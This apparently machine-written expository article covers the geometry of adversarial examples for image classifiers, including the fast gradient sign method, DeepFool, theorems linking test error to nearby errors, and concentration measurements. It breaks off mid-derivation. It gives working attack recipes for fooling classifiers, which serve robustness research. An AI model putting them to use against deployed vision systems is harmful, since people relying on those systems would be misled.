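# The geometry of adversarial examples and the generation of hard positives for image classifiers

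## Adversarial examples, hard positives and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are learned from labelled pictures. They label ordinary photographs well, but a change too faint for a person to notice can make them label the same photograph wrongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described this weakness in deep networks and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Researchers study the geometry of these examples, meaning where the wrongly labelled images lie around a correctly labelled one, and also generate difficult images to test classifiers or train better ones.

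### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers, one brightness value for each colour at each pixel. Three image datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each is greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the ImageNet benchmark, whose 2012 edition has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A common input size for ImageNet networks is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers for a colour photograph.

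An image made of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions. At each point, the classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. This divides the space into decision regions, each a set of points with the same label. The decision boundary between two regions is the surface where the two classes tie for the highest score. The regions cover the whole space, so the classifier also labels the static and meaningless patterns that make up nearly all of it.

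Altering an image moves its point. This move, called the perturbation, is a list of n changes with a direction and a length. Researchers usually measure the length with either the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. Suppose black is 0 and full brightness is 1, so that the smallest step in a standard 8-bit image file is 1/255. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 color photograph by one such step gives an L-infinity norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of 1.52. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 1.73. The two changes are therefore nearly equal in L2 norm but differ by a factor of 255 in L-infinity norm.

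*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the minimal perturbation of an image as the shortest one that changes the classifier's label. Its length is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary.

### Hard positives, hard negatives and fooling images

If a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog, adding a faint pattern can change the label to "cat" although a person sees the same dog as before. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. If the pattern is then made stronger, the picture can become visibly grainy and keep the label "cat" while still plainly showing a dog. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, call such an image a hard positive because it belongs to the dog class but the classifier gets it wrong. They generated hard positives by scaling adversarial perturbations up past the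 minimum needed to change the label, including some from their own "hot/cold" method, which pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class. The term also fits an unaltered photograph of a dog from an odd angle, if the classifier mislabels it. In this sense, an adversarial example is a hard positive that lies close to a correctly labelled original.

Closeness in either norm is only a rough guide to what people notice. Rozsa and colleagues point out that a small shift or rotation leaves an image plausible to a person but can produce large pixel differences along every sharp edge.

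A hard negative is the opposite case, such as a picture of a shaggy rug, with no dog in it, that the classifier labels "dog". Object detectors have to reject enormous numbers of image patches that contain no object, and their designers have long collected the worst mistakes for further training, which is called hard negative mining. Szegedy and colleagues, however, used "hard negative" for images whose true class gets too low a probability, which are called hard positives here.

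A fooling image is one that a classifier labels confidently but a person cannot recognise as anything, such as a patch of coloured static labelled "dog". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images by randomly mutating patterns and keeping those that the classifier scored higher. The classifier's confidence reached 99.99% for many familiar objects. Dogs and cats were among the harder classes to make fooling images for, perhaps because ImageNet contains so many breeds that the network must distinguish.

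### How a gradient finds an adversarial direction

Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed pictures, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the routine that computes the slopes for training, also computes the slopes for all 150,528 pixel values in a single pass.

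Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each pixel value moves by e, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the gradient stays constant over the step, no other perturbation with an L-infinity norm of e raises the loss more. Under a limit on the L2 norm, the perturbation that raises the loss most is proportional to the gradient, so pixels whose gradients are larger in magnitude change more.

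The recipe works well for how little computation it needs. On MNIST with e = 0.25, which leaves the digits legible, a maxout network (a type built from nearly linear units) mislabelled 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, changing pixel values by the smallest 8-bit step was enough to make GoogLeNet label an image of a panda as a gibbon.

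The fast gradient sign method also produces larger perturbations than are needed to change the label. The DeepFool algorithm treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to where that approximation places the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool's average was 2 to 3% for their two CIFAR-10 networks and 11 to 20% for their two MNIST networks. These figures are upper estimates of the minimal perturbation, because the true minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that DeepFool's perturbations often do not.

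An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that has a different design or was trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples that are regenerated as its weights change, each with its original label. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9% this way, but they measured it against only a single one-step attack. Robust accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks within a size limit. The choice of attack matters a great deal. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how several defences accepted at one 2018 conference were broken soon after acceptance, because they had only hidden the useful gradients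 from the attacker.

### A linear classifier, worked through

For one kind of classifier the geometry is exact. Let a linear classifier compute the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and w·x means multiplying each weight by its pixel value and adding up the products. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0, and the L2 distance to it from an image x is

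|w·x + b| / ||w||

where ||w|| is the L2 norm of the weights. The shortest way there runs along w itself.

For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.9) has a score of 2.4 + 3.6 − 2 = 4. Since ||w|| is 5, the image is 4/5 = 0.8 from the boundary, and the perturbation (−0.48, −0.64) moves it there. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most e should lower both by e. In general, such a change moves the score by e times the sum of the |wᵢ|, which is 7e here, so the image reaches the boundary at e = 4/7, or about 0.57. That is a very large change to a pixel, and a two-pixel classifier has no adversarial examples in the usual sense.

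Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on the fact that the sum has more terms when the image has more pixels. If the average weight has size m, the score moves by e·m·n, which grows in proportion to n while the change to each pixel stays invisible. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the growth rate to √n. Designers normally give a network's initial weights a typical size near 1/√n, because otherwise the signals would grow from layer to layer, and with m at that size, e·m·n is proportional to √n. The table compares both rates for a change of one brightness step, e = 1/255.

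| Image | n | Score change, every weight ±0.01 | Score change, every weight ±1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. With weights of ±1/√n, choosing the sign of each pixel's change at random moves the score by about 0.004 at any image size. Adversarially chosen signs move it √n times as far, or 388 times as far on the largest images.

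Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score w·x also grows with n, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to it. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one on the original MNIST digits and one on copies enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the test digits took changes of the same visible strength. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a different result with convolutional networks. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels, accuracy stayed the same but vulnerability rose roughly as √n.

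The two results are compatible. Enlarging an image adds no information, and a classifier can keep its old decisions by splitting each old weight among the copies of its pixel. The weights then shrink like 1/n and their sum stays the same. A simple linear classifier apparently ends up near that solution. The weights of deep networks start at a scale of 1/√n, and ordinary training does not shrink them all the way to 1/n, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size. Small changes can add up in high dimensions, but whether they do depends on the weights learned in training.

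Linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin created two classes of images with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, so the only way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the other colour, which also changes the class for a person.

### Pockets or broad regions

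The first two accounts of adversarial examples described very different geometries. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the wrongly labelled points are extremely improbable and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A number picked at random from the number line is almost surely irrational, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. A rule that was right on every irrational number and wrong on every fraction would almost surely pass a random test, yet it would have errors arbitrarily close to every correct answer. In this account, adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, which a test set almost never hits but a directed search finds easily. Szegedy and colleagues attributed the pockets to the high non-linearity of deep networks but, as Tanay and Griffin object, did not explain how training would create them.

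Goodfellow and colleagues answered a year later that the regions are broad and exist because networks are too linear. Many networks use units that pass a positive input through unchanged and output zero otherwise, because these nearly linear units are easy to train. If the loss is close to linear around an image, moving in any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and the attacker only has to move far enough. They followed one such direction from an MNIST image of a 4. The class scores rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over long stretches of the line.

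Their better evidence is that adversarial examples transfer between models. If these examples lay in tiny pockets produced by the quirks of one network, the pockets should not appear in the same places in another. Averaging twelve networks in an ensemble should also smooth out such quirks, yet the ensemble still mislabelled 87.9% of the examples made against just one of its members. Different models also tended to give the same wrong answer. When a maxout network and a simple linear model both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The agreement was 54.3% between the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near learned reference points and is far from linear. These results count heavily against isolated pockets, but they are weaker support for linearity as the cause, since networks that learn the same patterns from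 the same data would also share their mistakes.

Later measurements have tested both accounts, and they count against linearity in the strict sense. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within small pieces of the input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports where a straight line crosses from one piece to the next. The line from an image to its fast gradient sign example crosses many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction. There is still support for approximate linearity. In CIFAR-10 networks trained in several different ways, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly for changes of 0.5% of the pixel range. Both findings can hold if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. To test the claim about breadth, researchers have since counted the independent directions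 that lead out of a decision region, which a trace along one line through one digit cannot show.

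## Theorems and noise tests linking ordinary errors to nearby ones

Even an accurate classifier mislabels some ordinary test images. For certain kinds of data, researchers have proved that even a small rate of such errors means almost every correctly labelled point is close to an error, whatever the classifier's design. If photographs are data of that kind, the ordinary error rate is enough to explain adversarial examples, without a special flaw in neural networks such as excess linearity. The proofs are fairly short, but it is hard to find out whether photographs meet their assumptions.

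### Why a small region lies close to most points

The proofs rely on isoperimetric inequalities, which set a minimum on how much a region grows when you add every point within a given distance of it. The oldest one concerns flat shapes. Among all shapes with the same area, the disc has the shortest perimeter, so a thin band around a disc adds less area than a band of the same width around any other shape. On the surface of a sphere, a round cap, like the one around the North Pole, grows less than any other region of the same area.

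On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of 78.5 degrees, far from almost all of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, however, each point has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of only about 1/√n. When n is large, nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. A cap covering 1% of the surface has to extend down to a height of about 2.33/√n above the equator, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1% of a bell curve.

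| Dimensions | Latitude at which a cap with 1% of the surface begins |
|---|---|
| 3 | 78.5° |
| 500 | 6.0° |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 2.4° |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 0.34° |

In 500 dimensions, half of the sphere is thus within 6 degrees of the 1% cap, and widening the cap by 12 degrees makes it cover 99% of the sphere. No region of the same size grows more slowly than a cap, so arranging that 1% in another pattern only brings it closer to the remaining points.

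### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task on which this geometry holds exactly. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. One sphere has radius 1 and the other has radius 1.3, and half the points lie on each. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

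A directed search still found errors. It followed the gradient from a correctly labelled point and returned to the sphere after every step, so each candidate still belonged to its class. On the inner sphere, the average distance to an error was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. With the same training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

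A theorem by Gilmer and colleagues limits how far away the errors can be. If a classifier mislabels a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top share p of a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only about 0.23 for one error in ten million. They compared 60 networks, of three designs and with five sizes of training set, at several points during training. At each measured error rate, the errors lay nearly as far away as the theorem allows, so on this task the errors can be further away only if there are far fewer of them.

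A simpler network shows how such rare errors survive training. Its hidden units square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid with 500 axes and one coefficient per axis. The network classifies every point correctly if each coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, every coefficient ended up in that range. With a million training points, most fell outside it, yet the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can cause an error by shifting that length onto the axes with the wrong coefficients. Gilmer and colleagues also started training this network from a perfect solution. The average loss fell, but errors had appeared within 1,000 steps, because training minimizes the average loss and not the number of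 errors.

### A theorem for pixel arrays

Images do not lie on a sphere. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with n dimensions, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem for the cube. It makes two assumptions about a class. The classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, which holds for every class except possibly one. The images of the class are also spread out, in the sense that their probability density nowhere exceeds U times the density of a uniform spread over the cube. A random image of the class is then either mislabelled already or within an L2 distance r of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

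1 − U · exp(−2πr²) / (2πr)

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, although the diagonal of the cube grows as √n. If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and 99.97% of its images would be mislabelled or within a distance of 1 of an image with another label. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a distance of 1 is less than a change of one brightness step in every value.

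But photographs are far from evenly spread, so U can be very large. If the images of a class filled only a smaller cube with sides half as long, U would be 2 to the power n. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the formula would then guarantee nothing until r reached about 18, which is a third of the full cube's diagonal and would change any picture drastically. U is unknown for real photographs, so the distance at which the guarantee begins for them is also unknown.

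The result is weaker still for the L-infinity norm, which most attacks use. The same formula applies, but it gives no useful bound when each pixel value can change by at most, say, 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a better proof could not improve the bound much, because some regions of the cube expand almost as slowly as the formula allows. A classifier could also escape the theorem by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, but an attacker could then push photographs into the "don't know" region.

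Shafahi and colleagues also support the earlier conclusion that enlarged images are easier to attack only because of the weights that training produces. They prove that replacing each pixel of a digit with a b by b block of copies multiplies the unavoidable L2 distance by exactly b, the same factor by which the image's L2 norm grows. Yet ordinary training produced more vulnerable networks on the enlarged digits. With or without adversarial training, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers of digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, though CIFAR-10 images have nearly as many values. Shafahi and colleagues plausibly attribute this gap to a lower U for CIFAR-10, because photographs vary more than digits do, but they did not measure U.

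Similar theorems cover other artificial data. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied strings of n random bits, like black-and-white images with each pixel set by a coin toss. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these strings, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise its error rate to 50%, and twice as many flips raise it to 99%. For 10,000 pixels, that is 117 and 234 flips. They add that none of the bounds proved by then, including their own, covers the distributions that generate real images.

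### Errors in random noise

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied noisy copies of one photograph at a time. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a separate random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The noisy copies follow a known distribution, so an isoperimetric inequality applies to it exactly.

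Suppose first that the decision boundary near the photograph is flat and lies at a distance D. The errors then fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat surface. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this component is a single random number with standard deviation s. A noisy copy crosses the boundary if the number exceeds D. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, the share of mislabelled copies is p = Φ(−D/s), and solving for D gives

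D = −s · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary fails on p = 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph when s = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 from the photograph. The noisy copies are typically s√n, or about 5.5, from the photograph, which is about 24 times as far.

For a boundary of any other shape, the equation gives an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. If errors make up a share p of the cloud, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the points within a distance r of an error make up at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s). This reaches one half when r = −s · Φ⁻¹(p), so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. The median distance equals this bound only when the errors fill a half-space.

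The limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph in the middle of the cloud. A classifier could mislabel every image more than 5.71 away from a certain CIFAR-10 photograph and label the rest correctly. At s = 0.1, it would fail on the 1% of copies with the longest noise. A typical copy would then be less than 0.2 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the photograph itself would be 5.71 away. Finding out whether real networks resemble the half-space or this shell requires measurements.

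Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a size limit. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of copies at noise level s = 0.05. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.11 in that case, and the attack found one at 0.12.

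The network also mislabelled the average of a large number of mislabelled noisy copies of that same image, even though this average was only 0.33 from the photograph, against about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. Averaging cancels the differences between copies and leaves the direction that the errors have in common. One would expect such a shared direction if most of the errors lay beyond the same nearly flat boundary.

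The formula's predictions are sometimes clearly wrong. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at s = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. But when allowed to target any wrong class, it found an "indri" at 0.024, ten times closer than the poodle rate suggested. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, errors were further away than its noise results implied. The formula failed most on an adversarially trained MNIST network, which withstood small perturbations well but recognised only 78.2% of digits in noise with s = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round pixel values towards black or white. Rounding removes small changes but doesn't help against larger ones, and it makes the boundary far from flat.

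For noisy copies of an image, a theorem limits how far away the nearest errors can be, given how often a network fails in noise. All five networks in the comparison came close to this limit. Measuring accuracy in noise is therefore also a quick way to check proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so this test would have revealed their weakness without any attack.

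These results explain why a network that fails on 1% of noisy copies can be expected to have errors nearby, but not why it fails on noisy images that people can recognize. Training on noise helps only partly. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at s = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The error rate in noise must also fall steeply to keep errors farther away. For a typical noisy copy at s = 0.6 to be more than 5 away from any error, a classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ in that noise. An ImageNet network trained at that noise level got about 40% of noisy test images wrong.

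### Searching in a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies cases between pure noise and a free search for the shortest perturbation. An attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, so the attacker can only combine m random patterns, in any proportions.

If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation that reaches it is perpendicular to it. Projecting this perturbation onto a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space shortens it to about √(m/n) of its length. Moving in the projected direction therefore approaches the boundary at about √(m/n) of the full rate, so the shortest perturbation within the subspace must be about √(n/m) times as long to reach it.

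With m equal to 1% of n, the factor is 10. An attack restricted to 1% of the dimensions can still be invisible on large images, since ten times DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet is under 2% of the image's length. With m = 1, the attacker can only choose how far to move along a single random line. The factor then varies a good deal from line to line but is about √n, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, in line with the gap between random and adversarially chosen signs in a linear classifier. A factor of this size is why networks can tolerate visible random noise on photographs very close to a boundary.

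Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks with 1,000 images each. The entries in the table are their averages multiplied out, to give the factor by which the restriction lengthened the perturbation.

| m as a share of n | √(n/m) | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
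| 1/36 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The law fits remarkably well for networks whose boundaries are not flat. Fawzi and colleagues proved that it still holds when the boundary curves somewhat, but only under a strict condition. When m is 1% of n, a ball whose radius is at least 500 times the size of the minimal perturbation must fit against the boundary on each side, at every point. They did not verify this condition, but took the close fit as indirect evidence that the boundaries curve little. Later studies have measured the curvature directly.

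They also showed that the subspace need not be random. In one demonstration, the attacker could only add up shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different strengths. This restricted the attacker to about one dimension in 228, for which the law gives a factor of 15. The resulting pattern changed the network's label to "pineapple", and the altered picture looked the same as the original.

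### How concentrated photographs are

The theorems about spheres, cubes and bit strings apply to photographs only if photographs are concentrated in the same sense, meaning that every region with a modest share of them lies close to nearly all the rest. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether this holds even for MNIST, because the digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas a sphere extends equally in all directions. They cut off the 1% of digits at the far end of the direction with the most variation. Digits were on average 6.59 away from that region, but only 1.3 away from the errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. When they cut across a direction with little variation instead, the region held only 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away. In data that vary this unevenly, the distance to an error depends on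 where the errors lie as well as on how many there are.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general measurement. They looked for a region that contains at least a set share of the images, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's size limit. If a classifier erred exactly on this region, the region's share of the images would be its ordinary error rate, and the share after expanding the region by the size limit would be its error rate under attack. For the L-infinity norm, they drew boxes around the densest clusters of training images and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. They measured both shares on separate test images.

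On CIFAR-10, a search found a region that covered 5.9% of the images and grew to 18.1% when expanded to include every image within 8/255 of it. The adversarially trained network taken as the state of the art had an error rate of 12.7%, which rose to 53% under attack. A second search, for a region of about the network's own error rate, found one that grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. Concentration could therefore account for at most part of the network's errors under attack. On MNIST the gap looked much smaller. With a limit of 0.3, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of 10.7% under attack, and the best region found covered 8.3% after expansion, so the network seemed to be near the limit set by concentration.

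A better search contradicted that last conclusion. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces whose boundaries are perpendicular to the main directions of variation in the data. They first tested the method on artificial Gaussian data, where the correct answer was 84.13%, and got 84.18%. On the same data, the older method had found no region that stayed below 100%. On images, the half-spaces grew far less than the boxes had.

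| Data and L-infinity limit | Error region before expansion | After expansion, Mahloujifar and colleagues | After expansion, Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5 to 6% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5 to 6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5 to 6% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

An example shows why a half-space can do so well. If a classifier fails only on the brightest 5% of photographs, a change of 8/255 per value raises an image's average brightness by at most about 3% of the full range, so an attacker can push only photographs that were already nearly bright enough into the error region. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of adversarial examples on these benchmarks, and the results support this for the datasets and size limits they tested.

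The measurement is limited because its imaginary classifier gives the true label everywhere outside its error region, and nobody knows whether any training method could produce such a classifier. Real errors are also unlikely to collect at one end of the brightness scale. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the search more realistic by allowing only error regions where the labels are uncertain enough. Adding this constraint can only raise the lowest achievable error rate under attack, so the half-space figures are best read as what the geometry of the data permits, not as a target for training.

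### What the theorems make inevitable

Human vision provides another test of the assumptions, because the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to any division of the cube into labels, including one made by a person. A person would label far less than half of all possible pixel arrays "dog", since nearly all are static. If dog photographs were spread out enough for the theorem to give a strong guarantee at a small distance, most of them would lie within that distance of an image that the person would not call a dog. But people still see a dog when pixels change by one brightness step, so dog photographs cannot be spread out enough for the theorem to give a strong guarantee at that distance.

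Theorems that start from an error rate are harder to test on people, because they compare a classifier with the true labels, and the true label of a photograph is itself a careful human judgement. Hurried viewers do make mistakes, and Diochnos and colleagues mention an experiment that looked for images to confuse people with little time to decide. People have no known errors close to clean photographs, but this is weaker evidence than the same result would be for a network, because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain to search for such errors.

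The theorem also applies to people looking at very noisy images. Suppose a viewer's answer depends only on the pixels, and the viewer misreads one in a hundred noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour photograph at s = 0.6. At least half of the copies must then lie within 1.4 of a misread one, which is less than one brightness step per value. This is plausible, because a barely legible picture may well be one small change away from being misread. The noise theorem therefore applies to any imperfect observer and does not identify a defect specific to neural networks.

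Another group of theorems does not depend on ordinary errors. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguishes these from results that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test error. Their proofs pair images from two equally common classes. If an attacker can turn a certain cat picture into a certain dog picture within the size limit, no classifier can be right about both under attack, because it must give the dog picture a single label. If such pairs cover a share q of each class, every classifier has an error rate of at least q/2 under attack, even if it is perfect on unaltered images. This bound is weak for photographs at the usual limits, since pictures of different classes are rarely that close together. Prescott and colleagues note that an earlier estimate of this type on image datasets was near zero for the L-infinity norm.

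Shafahi and colleagues call the question "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker. Any classifier with a measurable error rate on points from a high-dimensional sphere has errors close to most of those points. The same holds for noisy copies of a photograph if the classifier gets a measurable share of them wrong. No theorem requires a classifier to have errors within an imperceptibly small change of clean photographs. The measured geometry of CIFAR-10 would allow a classifier with about 5% ordinary error and little more than 6% error under attacks of size 8/255. The errors real networks make so close to clean photographs must therefore come largely from where training places their decision boundaries.

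## Measuring the directions in which an image is close to misclassification

The length of the minimal perturbation measures how far an image is from the nearest decision boundary, but not how many different directions lead to one. To count them, researchers look for adversarial directions that are perpendicular to one another. Perpendicular directions have no component in common, so this avoids counting nearly identical directions as separate weaknesses. Published counts range from one direction per image to more than 200, and much of this variation comes from differences in the search method.

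### Noise probes and flip points

*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) describes an early test that added random noise to adversarial images to see whether they kept their wrong labels. The test used 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. A linear classifier and a convolutional network classified MNIST digits, and the third was the ImageNet network OverFeat. The noise had the same mean as the perturbation that had created the adversarial image, and between 1/32 and 32 times its variance. The test applied each noise level to 100 copies of each image.

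Removing the wrong label completely took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, especially for OverFeat, which suggests that adversarial images do not lie in tiny regions. The labels of the unaltered photographs were even more stable under noise. Results varied widely between images. When the noise had the same variance as the perturbation, OverFeat usually either kept its label on all 100 noisy copies of an image or changed it on all of them.

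This is evidence against pockets, but noise is a poor way to count directions. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, so noise as long as the original perturbation typically moves an image towards a flat boundary by only about 1/383 of that length. An adversarial image slightly past a single flat boundary would therefore also stay misclassified. Adding noise to clean images is just as uninformative. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes a test with 2,000 random perturbations per image, each five times as long as the smallest successful attack. Typically, fewer than 5% of images were misclassified under even one of them.

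Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured how far images were from the decision boundary by searching for each image's closest flip point, their term for the nearest point on that boundary. Their network classified CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes, using 200 numbers that summarise the image's pattern at different scales instead of the pixels. The distances varied widely. One image was 0.178 from its closest flip point and another was 2.14 away. An attack with a size limit of 0.5 cannot succeed on the more distant image. On the closer one, a standard attack with that limit returned an adversarial example 0.494 from the image, far beyond the boundary, because the attack makes the wrong class as likely as the limit allows.

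They also followed the gradient from each image until the label changed. The distance travelled was on average only 1.06 times the shortest distance, although the gradient often pointed well away from the closest flip point. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance D, for example, a line at an angle θ to the shortest route reaches it after D / cos θ, which is only 6% further at 19 degrees. The boundary is therefore nearly as close in many directions as in the closest one, and an attacker who accepts longer perturbations can choose directions that are perpendicular to each other.

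### Counting directions from the gradient

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a method of counting. Suppose the attacker may use perturbations of L2 length e, and the label changes once the loss has risen by g. If the loss is linear near the image, a perturbation raises it by e · ||∇ₓJ|| · a, where ∇ₓJ is the gradient and a is the perturbation's alignment with it. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Setting the rise equal to g gives the alignment that a perturbation needs:

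a = g / (e · ||∇ₓJ||)

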